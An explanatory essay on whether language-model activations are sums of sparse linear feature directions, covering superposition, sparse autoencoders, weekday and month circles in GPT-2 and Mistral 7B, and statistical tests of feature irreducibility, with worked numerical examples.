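# Do curved, magnitude-coded and unexplained activations show that linear sparse features are only an approximation?

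## What is the linear sparse picture of a network's features?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network arrives at its output by examining the numbers inside it. Much of their work relies on the linear sparse picture of how a network stores information. At each step of its computation, the network holds a long list of numbers. In this picture, the list is a sum of *directions*, each standing for one concept, such as Korean text or a citation in an academic paper. The picture is linear because the directions add up, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. It is sparse because only a few directions, out of perhaps millions, are in use at once.

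### Activations, directions and dot products

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers that is several thousand long in a large model. The model's layers then revise these vectors one after another. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an *activation*.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP transforms each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, can write the rule for a layer ℓ as

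h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update.

The activation at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so it is the obvious place to look for what a network represents.

A direction is a vector of length one. The dot product of an activation and a direction measures how far the activation extends along that direction. It is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Each neuron in an MLP takes the dot product of its input with a row of learned weights, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give this as a reason to expect concepts to lie along directions, because a neuron in the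 next layer can pick out such a concept in a single step, while a concept stored in a nonlinear code would take more steps. They also cite older findings on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

In the simplest version of the idea, each concept has its own neuron, but this mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If such a network has units that each represent one concept, they are not single neurons.

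### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation for these mixed neurons. A *feature* here is a variable that the network represents in its activations. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. Features stored this way can interfere with one another. When one feature is present, the dot products with its near neighbors are not quite zero, so those features look slightly present too. If features are rare, few are present together and the interference stays small. A ReLU with a negative bias can then remove most of the remaining interference.

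"Toy Models of Superposition" tested whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions, using a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x holds n invented features, each of them zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the input into m numbers, h = Wx, and the network has to recover the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features and two dimensions, when all five features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs, and at 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

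It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues were unsure which of their findings to generalize, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are not enough to establish it, because Bricken and colleagues also found them in networks trained so that only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules superposition out.

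### The equation, and a small example

Written out, the picture is

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_M v_M,

where x is an activation, each v is a feature's direction, each f is the strength of that feature, M is much larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all the f's are zero. The strengths can depend on the text in as complicated a way as one likes. Only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be linear.

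Take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 2. The activation is (2, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If feature 2 is also present, at strength 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. After the ReLU, feature 2 reads 0 instead of 1, and feature 1 reads 1.5 instead of 2. This error is called interference, and it is severe here because the directions are 120 degrees apart, far from a right angle. In thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller.

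The strengths can still be recovered from the activation if they cannot be negative and at most two features are present, because (2, 1, 0) is then the only set of strengths that produces it. Without the limit of two, (3, 2, 1) produces the same activation, and so do infinitely many other sets, because the three directions add up to zero. Sparsity is therefore necessary when there are more features than dimensions, because an activation does not determine which features are present unless something limits how many there can be.

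### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. The usual tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions. Its encoder computes a strength for each dictionary entry,

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ),

and its decoder adds the entries back together,

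x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where the encoder weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ all come from training. An entry of this dictionary, with the direction it adds when active, is a *latent*. Many researchers simply call it a feature, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that "latent" avoids a word with several meanings already. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts four: a neuron, a direction, a dictionary entry and a component of a circuit. The separate word matters here, because whether latents are the network's features is the point at issue.

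Training adjusts the SAE to lower, on average over a great many activations, the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the squared length of what the SAE failed to rebuild. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. It sums the latents' strengths, which stands in for counting the active latents because a count stays flat under small changes and so gives training no gradient. Each direction dᵢ must keep length one. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents.

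The penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strong a feature is. If a single latent fits an activation perfectly at strength a, the loss is lowest at a − λ/2. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, and a JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold and passes the full value of anything above it.

An encoder of this kind makes one pass and does not search for the best sparse combination. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the amortization gap. In the three-feature example, the strength of feature 1 follows one linear formula when feature 2 accompanies it and a different one when feature 3 does, and a single ReLU cannot compute both. An SAE can therefore leave errors even where the linear sparse picture is exactly true. Bricken and colleagues chose the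 weak encoder on purpose, because a stronger search might recover features that the network's own simple layers cannot read.

The loss also doesn't measure how later layers use an activation. An SAE learns directions that rebuild the activations with only a few active at a time, but the network may not use those directions. To test whether it does, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change the activation during a run and see what happens to later layers or the output.

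### Measuring what is left over

The *reconstruction error*, or unexplained remainder, is the true activation minus the rebuilt one, x − x̂. In the example above, suppose an SAE has the right three directions and uses plain dot products followed by a ReLU. It rebuilds (1.5, 0.87) as (1.5, 0), so the error is (0, 0.87). The squared length of the error is 0.75, a quarter of the activation's squared length of 3.

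The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) makes the same comparison across a whole body of text, measuring from the mean activation x̄ instead of from zero:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖².

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 1. "Explained" has only this statistical sense. FVU can also mislead, because it weights each direction by its variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that in some models a few enormous values put nearly all the variance along one direction. An SAE that reconstructs that direction accurately then scores well almost regardless of the rest. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had an FVU of 0.04 percent, but 33 percent with the dominant direction set aside.

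### Two readings of the dictionary

Even if an SAE rebuilds activations well, the question remains whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description that researchers supply afterwards. Bricken and colleagues raised this question without taking a side, but they found similar features in separately trained networks, which suggests that features are more than a by-product of describing one network.

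On the realist reading, the dictionary lists the units the network computes with. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a similar claim, that features are a network's fundamental components, as a core working assumption of the field. It also explains what philosophers mean by a representation: an internal component whose function is to carry information and so to drive behavior. A direction that correlates with Korean text but has no effect on later layers would not meet this definition. The realist reading is correct for the toy model, because Elhage and colleagues chose its features themselves, and they call its superposed structure "ground truth", but nobody has such a list of features for a language model.

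Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to make the realist reading testable without one. They assume that the equation holds exactly, with at most K features present at a time. They prove that, if the inputs combine features in enough different ways, any smaller dictionary that fits as exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. Under further assumptions, progressively larger SAEs should therefore recover more of the same list, starting with the most common features. In two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70 percent of the features from dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries.

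The other reading treats a dictionary as a useful summary that a researcher can make coarser or finer. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) favored this reading in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, after studying SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They reasoned that true units should form one complete list of indivisible items. Yet when they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, a latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty encourages such compounds. For example, six directions are enough to represent three colors and three shapes, but every blue square then activates two of them. If the dictionary instead has nine entries, one per combination, a blue square activates only one.

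These findings conflict less than you would expect from the titles. Peng and colleagues expect small dictionaries to be incomplete, and broad features to split at medium sizes and return at larger ones if the sparsity setting is right. The two groups also studied different kinds of model. The 70 percent figure is decent evidence that SAEs find something stable in the activations, but stability does not show that later layers use it.

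### The weak claim and the strong claim

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that activations are sums of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two versions in the 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak version is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong version is that all or the vast majority are.

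There is good evidence for the weak claim. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes a model's behavior as expected. But even many such successes can't establish the strong claim, because researchers who search with linear tools will mostly find linear structure. Smith accepts the weak claim but argues against the strong one, and Barez and colleagues call linearity a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

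The strong claim is also easy to make true by definition. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a big enough dictionary could give every data point its own latent, which would reconstruct every activation without explaining any of them. So the claim has content only if it limits what counts as a feature, and those limits are in dispute. Chris Olah, one of the originators of the superposition work, has since revised the definition of linearity so that a feature need not be one-dimensional.

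Treating an SAE's dictionary as a full inventory of the network's units requires something close to the strong claim, while using it as a summary requires only the weak one. Three problems are relevant to this distinction. The values of a concept may lie along a circle or a curve, so that no single direction represents all of them. A network may use the length of a vector to distinguish different items, whereas in the linear picture length represents only how strongly a feature is present. SAEs also leave part of the network's activations unexplained, and that part could be noise or structure that nobody has found yet.

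## Does a multidimensional feature contradict linearity?

A concept whose values lie on a circle has no single direction, so it contradicts the linear representation hypothesis as Elhage and colleagues stated it in 2022, which gives every feature one direction. It doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that an activation is a sum of separate contributions, which matters more to most interpretability work. Researchers have used "linear" for both claims, and for a few others.

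### Several claims under one word

The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* lists three uses of "linear representation". Differences between word vectors can be parallel, as in the "king" and "queen" example. A linear classifier, or probe, can predict a concept from an activation. Adding a fixed vector to an activation, called steering, can change one concept in the output without changing the others. It isn't obvious that these three properties should occur together, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proved that they can. The paper gives one definition for the vectors of output words, which leads to probes, and another for the vectors of input contexts, which leads to steering. The two coincide under a suitable rule for measuring angles. However, the talk's running examples are two-way contrasts,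 such as English or French, so they leave open how to represent the seven days of the week.

Chris Olah addressed that case in a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The 2022 definition combined two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah now uses "linear" only for the second claim, which has two conditions. The first, *composition as addition*, is that a network represents two features together by adding their individual vectors. The second, *intensity as scaling*, is that it represents a feature more strongly by multiplying that feature's vector by a larger number.

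Olah thinks the second claim, that features add and scale, is much more fundamental. Most existing methods need little change if some features are multidimensional, but if features do not add and scale, "it's back to the drawing board", starting with how to interpret a network's weights. This is because a weight matrix acts on a sum term by term, so as long as activations are sums of features, a researcher can study what the matrix does to each feature separately. The Anthropic note is informal, and Olah was "not at all confident" that its definitions would last.

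### Rays, angles and the days of the week

The two conditions allow a feature to fill a plane or a larger subspace, but they restrict its shape. Doubling or halving a vector on a feature's circle can change only the intensity, so every point on the half-line from the origin through that vector must have the same meaning. Olah calls this half-line a *ray*. Only a change of angle can change the meaning. As the intensity falls, the whole circle shrinks toward the origin, or toward another fixed point if the network adds a constant.

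Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) write the same idea as a formula in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. Each feature that is present contributes ρv to the activation, where the positive number ρ measures how strongly the feature is present and the unit vector v represents its value. The older hypothesis is the special case in which each feature has a fixed v.

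For the weekdays, put seven points evenly around a circle in the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional space, about 51 degrees apart:

Monday = (1, 0, 0), Tuesday = (0.62, 0.78, 0), Wednesday = (−0.22, 0.97, 0), and so on.

A passage strongly about Tuesday might have that feature at strength 2, which gives (1.25, 1.56, 0). The vector is longer but its angle is the same, so it still means Tuesday. Adding a second feature, French text, with direction (0, 0, 1) and strength 3 changes the activation to (1.25, 1.56, 3). The first two coordinates stay the same, so a later layer can read the day and the language separately.

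In superposition the two features would not be exactly at right angles, so the weekday could be read correctly only when its feature is strong enough relative to the interference from French. Suppose the direction for French is (0.1, 0, 0.995). At strength 3 it adds 0.3 to the first coordinate and moves the weekday angle from 51 degrees to 45, which is still closest to Tuesday. But if Tuesday is present only at strength 0.2, the same interference moves the angle to 20 degrees, which is closest to Monday.

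Addition also has a limit within the circle, because two days can add up to a third. Monday plus Wednesday, for example, is (0.78, 0.97, 0), which is exactly Tuesday at strength 1.25. Addition can therefore represent only combinations of different features, not two values of the same one. Modell and colleagues build in this restriction by assuming that a feature takes one value at a time.

Someone interested only in Tuesday can probe for its ray or steer with it as an ordinary direction. Olah therefore argues that successful probes and steering vectors still count as evidence for linearity, because they test whether features add and scale. But nothing in the geometry distinguishes the seven days' rays from the rays between them, and counting every ray as a feature would give infinitely many features.

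### What Engels and colleagues concede

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known circles, in which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days and months in order. The paper splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines, and that activations are sparse sums of those representations. It disputes only the first, and a footnote agrees that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

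Their replacement for the usual equation is

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Here each f is a short list of numbers, two for a circle, and each V is a matrix that places those numbers in a subspace almost at right angles to the others. They describe this as a stricter version of the old hypothesis, which could already express any point in a plane as a sum of two one-dimensional parts. The new version also requires each f to be irreducible, which roughly means that it does not split into simpler features.

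This concession covers less than Olah's definition, because the equation guarantees addition but puts no condition on scaling. Engels and colleagues give the example of a feature that maps each number token to its value on a line. Doubling the vector for 5 then produces the vector for 10, whereas it would produce a stronger 5 if scaling represented intensity.

### What would still break linearity

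Features would not combine by addition if the vector for Tuesday depended on which other features were present. A vector's length would not represent a feature's intensity if a network used different lengths along the same direction to store different items, as researchers have found in the "onion" representations of small recurrent networks.

Coordinates are a less obvious case. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the compass direction from one city to another, using pairs drawn from the 1,000 largest cities in the United States. A linear probe could read the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). Each coordinate lies along a direction, so it counts as a one-dimensional feature. Yet doubling a city's coordinates gives a different place rather than more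 of the same city. Likewise, doubling the cosine of an angle gives the cosine of another angle, or a number too large to be a cosine. Prieto and colleagues conclude that such features may be an exception to mathematical linearity.

So a feature can be linear in Olah's sense without being one-dimensional, as a circle can, and the reverse is also possible. Whether a feature is linear also depends on what one counts as the feature. The cosine and sine of a weekday's angle each fail the scaling condition, but together they pass it, because doubling both doesn't change the angle. A city's coordinates fail even together, because doubling both changes the location.

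A network could avoid the problem by bending the line into an arc. Modell and colleagues describe a code in which a value z sets the position along one direction, and a second direction adds whatever is needed to keep the total length at one. A dot product can still read z, and the length is free to represent intensity. Some evidence suggests that real models encode values in angles. When Modell and colleagues rescaled GPT-2's representations of the years 1900 to 1999 to length one, the order of the points along the resulting curve matched the order of the years with a rank correlation above 0.99. The direction alone is therefore enough to identify the year, at least approximately. But rescaling removes any information held in the length, so the test can't show that length represented only intensity.

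### Bushnaq's three assumptions

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, divides the linear picture differently, into three assumptions:

1. Features are one-dimensional, so a single number gives the value of each.
2. Features are linearly readable, so a dot product with the right vector approximately recovers that number.
3. Features together form a dictionary, so multiplying each feature's vector by its number and adding everything up gives the activation.

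Bushnaq thinks many people take the third assumption to follow from the first two. The counterexample is an imagined language model that stores a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional subspace. The fifty dimensions are attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal is a particular combination of their values. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read an attribute direction. One might use furriness to link animals to allergies, and circuits might also use the size direction for houses and economies. A dot product can read off each animal and each attribute as a single number, so the first two assumptions hold.

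The third fails because the activation is already a complete sum of animals and also a complete sum of attributes. In two dimensions, let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and bear (0.71, 0.71). When the activation is a bear, the dot products are 1 for bear and 0.71 for each attribute. Scaling each vector by its dot product and adding the results gives (1.42, 1.42), twice the true activation. Halving every number corrects the sum, but then the dictionary's numbers no longer match the ones the circuits read. Dropping the animals or the attributes also corrects it, but makes some circuits look far more complicated than they are. Without the attributes, a circuit that reads size would appear to have a thousand small connections, one to each animal.

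Some readers objected that such a model has no real concept of an elephant, since it could not represent one apart from its attributes. They considered the attributes the true units. Bushnaq accepted that an elephant cannot take arbitrary attributes in this model, but replied that the elephant direction is still special because circuits depend on it. This reply seems right if a feature is whatever later computation uses, but less so if a feature must be able to vary freely. The example is only a thought experiment, and nobody knows how common such overlapping descriptions are. Bushnaq guesses that the second assumption is mostly correct and the other two are false.

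This is a bigger problem for the idea of a single inventory of features than for Olah's conditions. Activations in the imagined model still add and scale, but under two dictionaries, and the activations alone do not show which one a given circuit uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay on the same difficulty, makes this point about SAEs in its discussion. An SAE trained on one layer cannot tell whether a network works with "red" and "square" or with "red square", because the network need not use the sparser description. One commenter answered that either description is a fair translation into human concepts, which may be enough for a readable summary.

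### Storing features linearly and reading them linearly

Olah considered making linear readability a third condition, and the weekday circle shows that this would add a requirement beyond the first two. The dot product with Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday at strength 1, but 1.25 for Monday at strength 2. No threshold on that dot product can separate the two days at every strength, though comparing the dot products with all seven days' directions can. Extra dimensions would help separate neighboring days, and Modell and colleagues found that the weekday and month loops in Mistral 7B bend through a third dimension, which the usual two-dimensional plots don't show.

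A successful probe doesn't always show that a feature can be reliably used in further computation. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features that a threshold can separate into present and absent from features whose value a dot product recovers with a small error on every input, and only the second kind can be used reliably. For example, if two features each read 0 when absent and anywhere from 1 to 10 when present, a combined reading of 5 could mean one feature or both.

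Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions an activation needs for its features to be linearly readable. They call it *linear representation* when the activation is a sum of feature vectors, and *linear accessibility* when a dot product recovers each feature's strength to within a fixed error. Let m be the number of features, k the most that can be present at once, and d the number of dimensions. If any method of recovery is allowed, d of about k log(m/k) is enough. If every feature must be linearly accessible, d of about k² log m is enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. In both cases the dimensions needed grow only logarithmically with m, but doubling k roughly doubles them in the first case and roughly quadruples them in the second.

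The square comes from the worst case, in which all k features present push a reading the same way, so each may contribute only 1/k of the permitted error. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so making the overlaps k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that neither cleverer arrangements nor adding a bias and a ReLU to each reading helps much. They also found that two features' vectors can be almost parallel, as long as the vector used to read each feature is nearly at right angles to the other feature's vector.

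A network may not need enough dimensions for the worst case. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) assumed random directions and asked how many dimensions make a misreading unlikely for any given set of k features. Pushes in random directions partly cancel, so about k log m dimensions are enough, where m is the total number of features. With a million features, 20 present at once, strengths between −1 and 1, a permitted error of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, the formula in Vompa's proof requires about 3,000 dimensions, which is within the range of current models. The worst-case construction of Garg and colleagues requires about 100,000. Real features are not random, however, and an unusual combination such as Christmas in July may lack the helpful overlaps that a familiar one has.

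Vompa points out that transformers can also, in principle, recover features over several steps, correcting the estimate each time. A model could then pack its features too densely for any single dot product to separate. The model would still store those features linearly, but the one-pass encoder of a standard SAE could miss them.

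## When does a subspace count as one feature?

Any two directions span a plane, so finding a plane in a network's activations does not show that the network has a two-dimensional feature. The plane may hold two one-dimensional features that often occur together. Engels and colleagues needed a rule to separate these cases because their version of the linear representation hypothesis replaces directions with subspaces. Without one, a researcher could merge any features into a single feature. Their rule depends only on how the activations spread over the subspace.

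### Separable clouds and mixtures

A candidate feature gives a short list of numbers f for each text on which it is active, two numbers if it fills a plane. Over many texts these lists form a cloud of points with some probability distribution p. Now rotate the cloud, shift it, and split its coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation, shift and split make the distribution separable or a mixture:

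- *Separable* means that a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- *Mixture* means that p = w p₁ + (1 − w) p₂ for some w between 0 and 1, where every point of p₁ has b = 0 and p₂ shares no points with p₁.

In a plane, a mixture has a positive share w of its points on a single line and the rest elsewhere. A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. The separability condition excludes unrelated facts that often appear together in text, and the mixture condition excludes features that are active at different times.

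*Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (Theis, 2006) introduced irreducible independent subspaces for separating mixed signals, and *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof that there is only one way to split data into such subspaces. Gaussian data are the standard exception, because a round Gaussian cloud splits into independent parts equally well along any set of perpendicular axes. A uniqueness result would be useful in interpretability, where researchers disagree about whether a single correct list of features exists. But this one applies only when the dimensions of the parts add up to the dimension of the whole space, and in superposition they add up to far more.

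Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The *separability index* is

S(f) = the smallest mutual information I(a; b) over all rotations.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and it is zero when a and b are independent. In two dimensions, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and keep the lowest mutual information.

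The *ε-mixture index* is

M_ε(f) is the largest share of points, over all choices of v and c, that satisfy |v · f + c| < ε × (root mean square of v · f + c).

M is the largest fraction of the cloud's points that a thin band can contain, at any position and angle. The band's half-width is ε times the typical distance of the points from its middle line, and Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

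### Four clouds

A Gaussian cloud is separable even when it looks like a slanted ellipse. If its two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, each carries 0.74 bits of information about the other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns them with the ellipse and makes the coordinates independent, so S is zero.

Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable pair. The two always occur together, because a text that names a place determines both. But if places are spread evenly over a rectangular map, knowing one coordinate doesn't help to guess the other.

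A one-hot code gives each value its own coordinate. Three dog breeds become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the breeds are equally common, the first coordinate is zero for two thirds of the points, so the code counts as a mixture. With seven equally common values, M rises from 2/3 to 6/7, or about 0.86.

A uniform circle is irreducible. It is not separable, because fixing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. It is not a mixture either, because a line crosses a circle at no more than two points, and two points have zero probability in a continuous distribution. Its mixture index M is still above zero, because the index counts the points in a band, which has some width. For a circle of radius 1 and ε = 0.1, a band through the center extends 0.07 to either side and contains only 4.5 percent of the points. The best band lies at the edge, where the circle runs nearly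 parallel to it. Its middle line is 0.887 from the center, and the root mean square distance of the points from that line is √(0.5 + 0.887²) = 1.13. The band extends ε times that distance, or 0.113, to either side, so it just reaches the edge of the circle. It covers 79 of the circle's 360 degrees, so M is 0.22.

### Seven points on a circle

Weekdays are a harder case because there are only seven of them. If seven equally common points lie at the corners of a regular heptagon, they are not separable, since S is 1.95 bits at the best rotation. But a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the points, so the formula classifies the heptagon as a mixture and therefore as reducible. This is consistent with Engels and colleagues' explanation of the formula, which says that a two-dimensional feature should fill its plane, without regions where its points concentrate.

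Their definition also describes the mixture condition as equivalent to a and b never being active at the same time, which supports the opposite conclusion. That condition is stricter than the formula, because it would require every point to lie on one of two perpendicular lines. Two lines can pass through at most four corners of a heptagon, so on this reading the weekdays are not a mixture and the heptagon is irreducible.

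At ε = 0.1, the mixture index barely separates the heptagon from the circle. The band can contain two of the heptagon's seven points, which gives an index of 0.29, compared with 0.22 for the circle. A narrower band would distinguish them, since at ε = 0.01 the circle's index falls to 0.07 while the heptagon's stays at 0.29.

If noise blurs each day from a point into a small cluster, no line holds a positive share of the distribution, so the heptagon is no longer a mixture under the formula either. A blurred one-hot code would also stop being a mixture. The exact definition is therefore little help in classifying real activations, and the result depends on the indices and the choice of ε.

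### The multidimensional superposition hypothesis

Engels and colleagues require every feature to be irreducible in their replacement for the older hypothesis. The features' subspaces must also be nearly orthogonal, or *δ-orthogonal*, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from any two of them is at most δ in absolute value. The first version of the paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024), also required features to be independent of one another wherever they occur together, but the published statement of the hypothesis omits this.

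An exact heptagon does not fit the hypothesis if we apply the mixture formula literally. It is reducible if we treat it as one two-dimensional feature, and treating it as seven one-dimensional features breaks the rule that features should be nearly orthogonal, because Monday and Tuesday have a dot product of 0.62. This looks like a flaw in the wording more than in the idea, and the stricter reading of "mixture" would fix it.

 

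Engels and colleagues bounded how many nearly orthogonal subspaces fit in d dimensions. The number of directions that fit with pairwise overlap of at most δ grows exponentially with dδ². Pairing these directions gives half as many planes, but two planes can overlap about twice as much as the directions that make them up. Keeping the planes' overlap to δ therefore requires directions that overlap by at most δ/2, which cuts the exponent to a quarter. If this construction is close to the best possible, a network can represent far more features when they are low-dimensional. However, the upper limit they prove is far higher, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

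### Searching GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

To look for irreducible features without knowing them in advance, Engels and colleagues used SAEs. Two latents could span a circle, but both would have to be active for nearly every point, and the sparsity penalty makes that expensive. A larger dictionary should instead place many latents around the circle, with neighbors pointing in similar directions. The search has three steps:

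1. Group the latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is the dot product of two unit vectors.
2. Run the SAE on many activations and rebuild each one from a single group's latents, skipping activations for which none of them is active.
3. Plot the rebuilt points along their main axes of variation (principal components), or score them with the two indices.

They first tried this on artificial data, in which each point lay on one of two circles in a ten-dimensional space. The grouping sorted the latents by circle, and the rebuilt points reproduced both circles almost exactly. They had given the clustering algorithm the correct number of groups, which made the task easier.

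Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of the clusters by eye. They found circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. The circles mostly appear in the second and third principal components, because the first tracks intensity, and the circle's radius changes with it. Across all three components, the shape is closer to a cone, which fits Olah's description of a circle that shrinks as its feature weakens.

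Engels and colleagues used the indices to check circles that people had already picked out. They averaged each index over several planes and ranked all 1,000 clusters by (1 − M) × S. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Under another reasonable way of combining the indices, days came 8th and years 12th, but months dropped to 105th. Other clusters near the top, including one for the word "such", were harder to interpret.

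For Mistral 7B, whose SAEs had 65,536 latents each, they linked every latent to its two nearest neighbors and cut any link with a similarity below 0.5. This gave about 2,700 clusters at layer 8. They inspected about 2,000 of them and found days and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. If the cutoff is too low, all the latents merge into one cluster, and if it is too high, every latent ends up alone. The weekday cluster appears over a fairly wide range in between.

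Engels and colleagues found only two or three circles among thousands of clusters. They don't know whether multidimensional features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, whether the clustering misses them, or whether people fail to recognize the ones it finds.

### How irreducible are the weekdays?

For the weekday cluster in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues measured an S of 0.95 bits and an M of 0.475 in the plane of the circle. The ideal shapes give some sense of scale:

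| Cloud | S (bits) | M at ε = 0.1 | Under the mixture formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.08 | Separable |
| Even spread over a rectangle | 0 | 0.11 | Separable |
| Uniform circle | Unlimited | 0.22 | Irreducible |
| Seven points on a circle | 1.95 | 0.29 | Mixture |
| Seven-way one-hot code | 0.59 | 0.86 | Mixture |
| GPT-2 weekdays, measured | 0.95 | 0.475 | Matter of degree |

So a single thin band contains almost half of the weekday points, far more than it would for a circle or a clean heptagon. Engels and colleagues judged an artificial cloud with an M of 0.26 to be a likely mixture, and by that standard the weekdays are also a likely mixture. Their case for the weekdays rests on a comparison with typical clusters, which have a higher M and a lower S. Part of the weekdays' high M may come from the SAE. Whenever only one latent in the cluster is active, the reconstructed point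 falls exactly on that latent's line, so sparse reconstruction pushes points onto a few lines however the network arranges them.

The scores also depend on which texts a researcher feeds the model. Suppose one corner quarter of the rectangular map is ocean, so the texts mention no places there. The cloud becomes an L shape, and latitude now carries 0.25 bits of information about longitude. No rotation makes the coordinates independent, because no rotation turns an L into a rectangle. By the exact definition, the map is now one irreducible feature, although the network's weights have not changed.

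Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their definitions "purely statistical" and say the resulting degree of reducibility may be subjective. Neither index depends on how later layers use the activation, so a circle could score perfectly even if the network doesn't use it.

The indices also don't measure whether the weekdays lie on the circle in order. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* treats this order as the interesting finding, rather than the fact that the days share a subspace. Shuffling the names of the days around the heptagon would leave both indices unchanged, because they depend on where the points are and not on which day each point represents.

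### Exclusive values, continuity and interventions

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, draw the boundary of a feature almost the opposite way. They start from mutually exclusive values. For example, if the previous token is "the", it cannot be any other token. They treat each set of such values as one variable and suggest that it is a single irreducible feature in Engels and colleagues' sense. But Engels and colleagues use a one-hot code, which is also a set of mutually exclusive values, as their example of a mixture.

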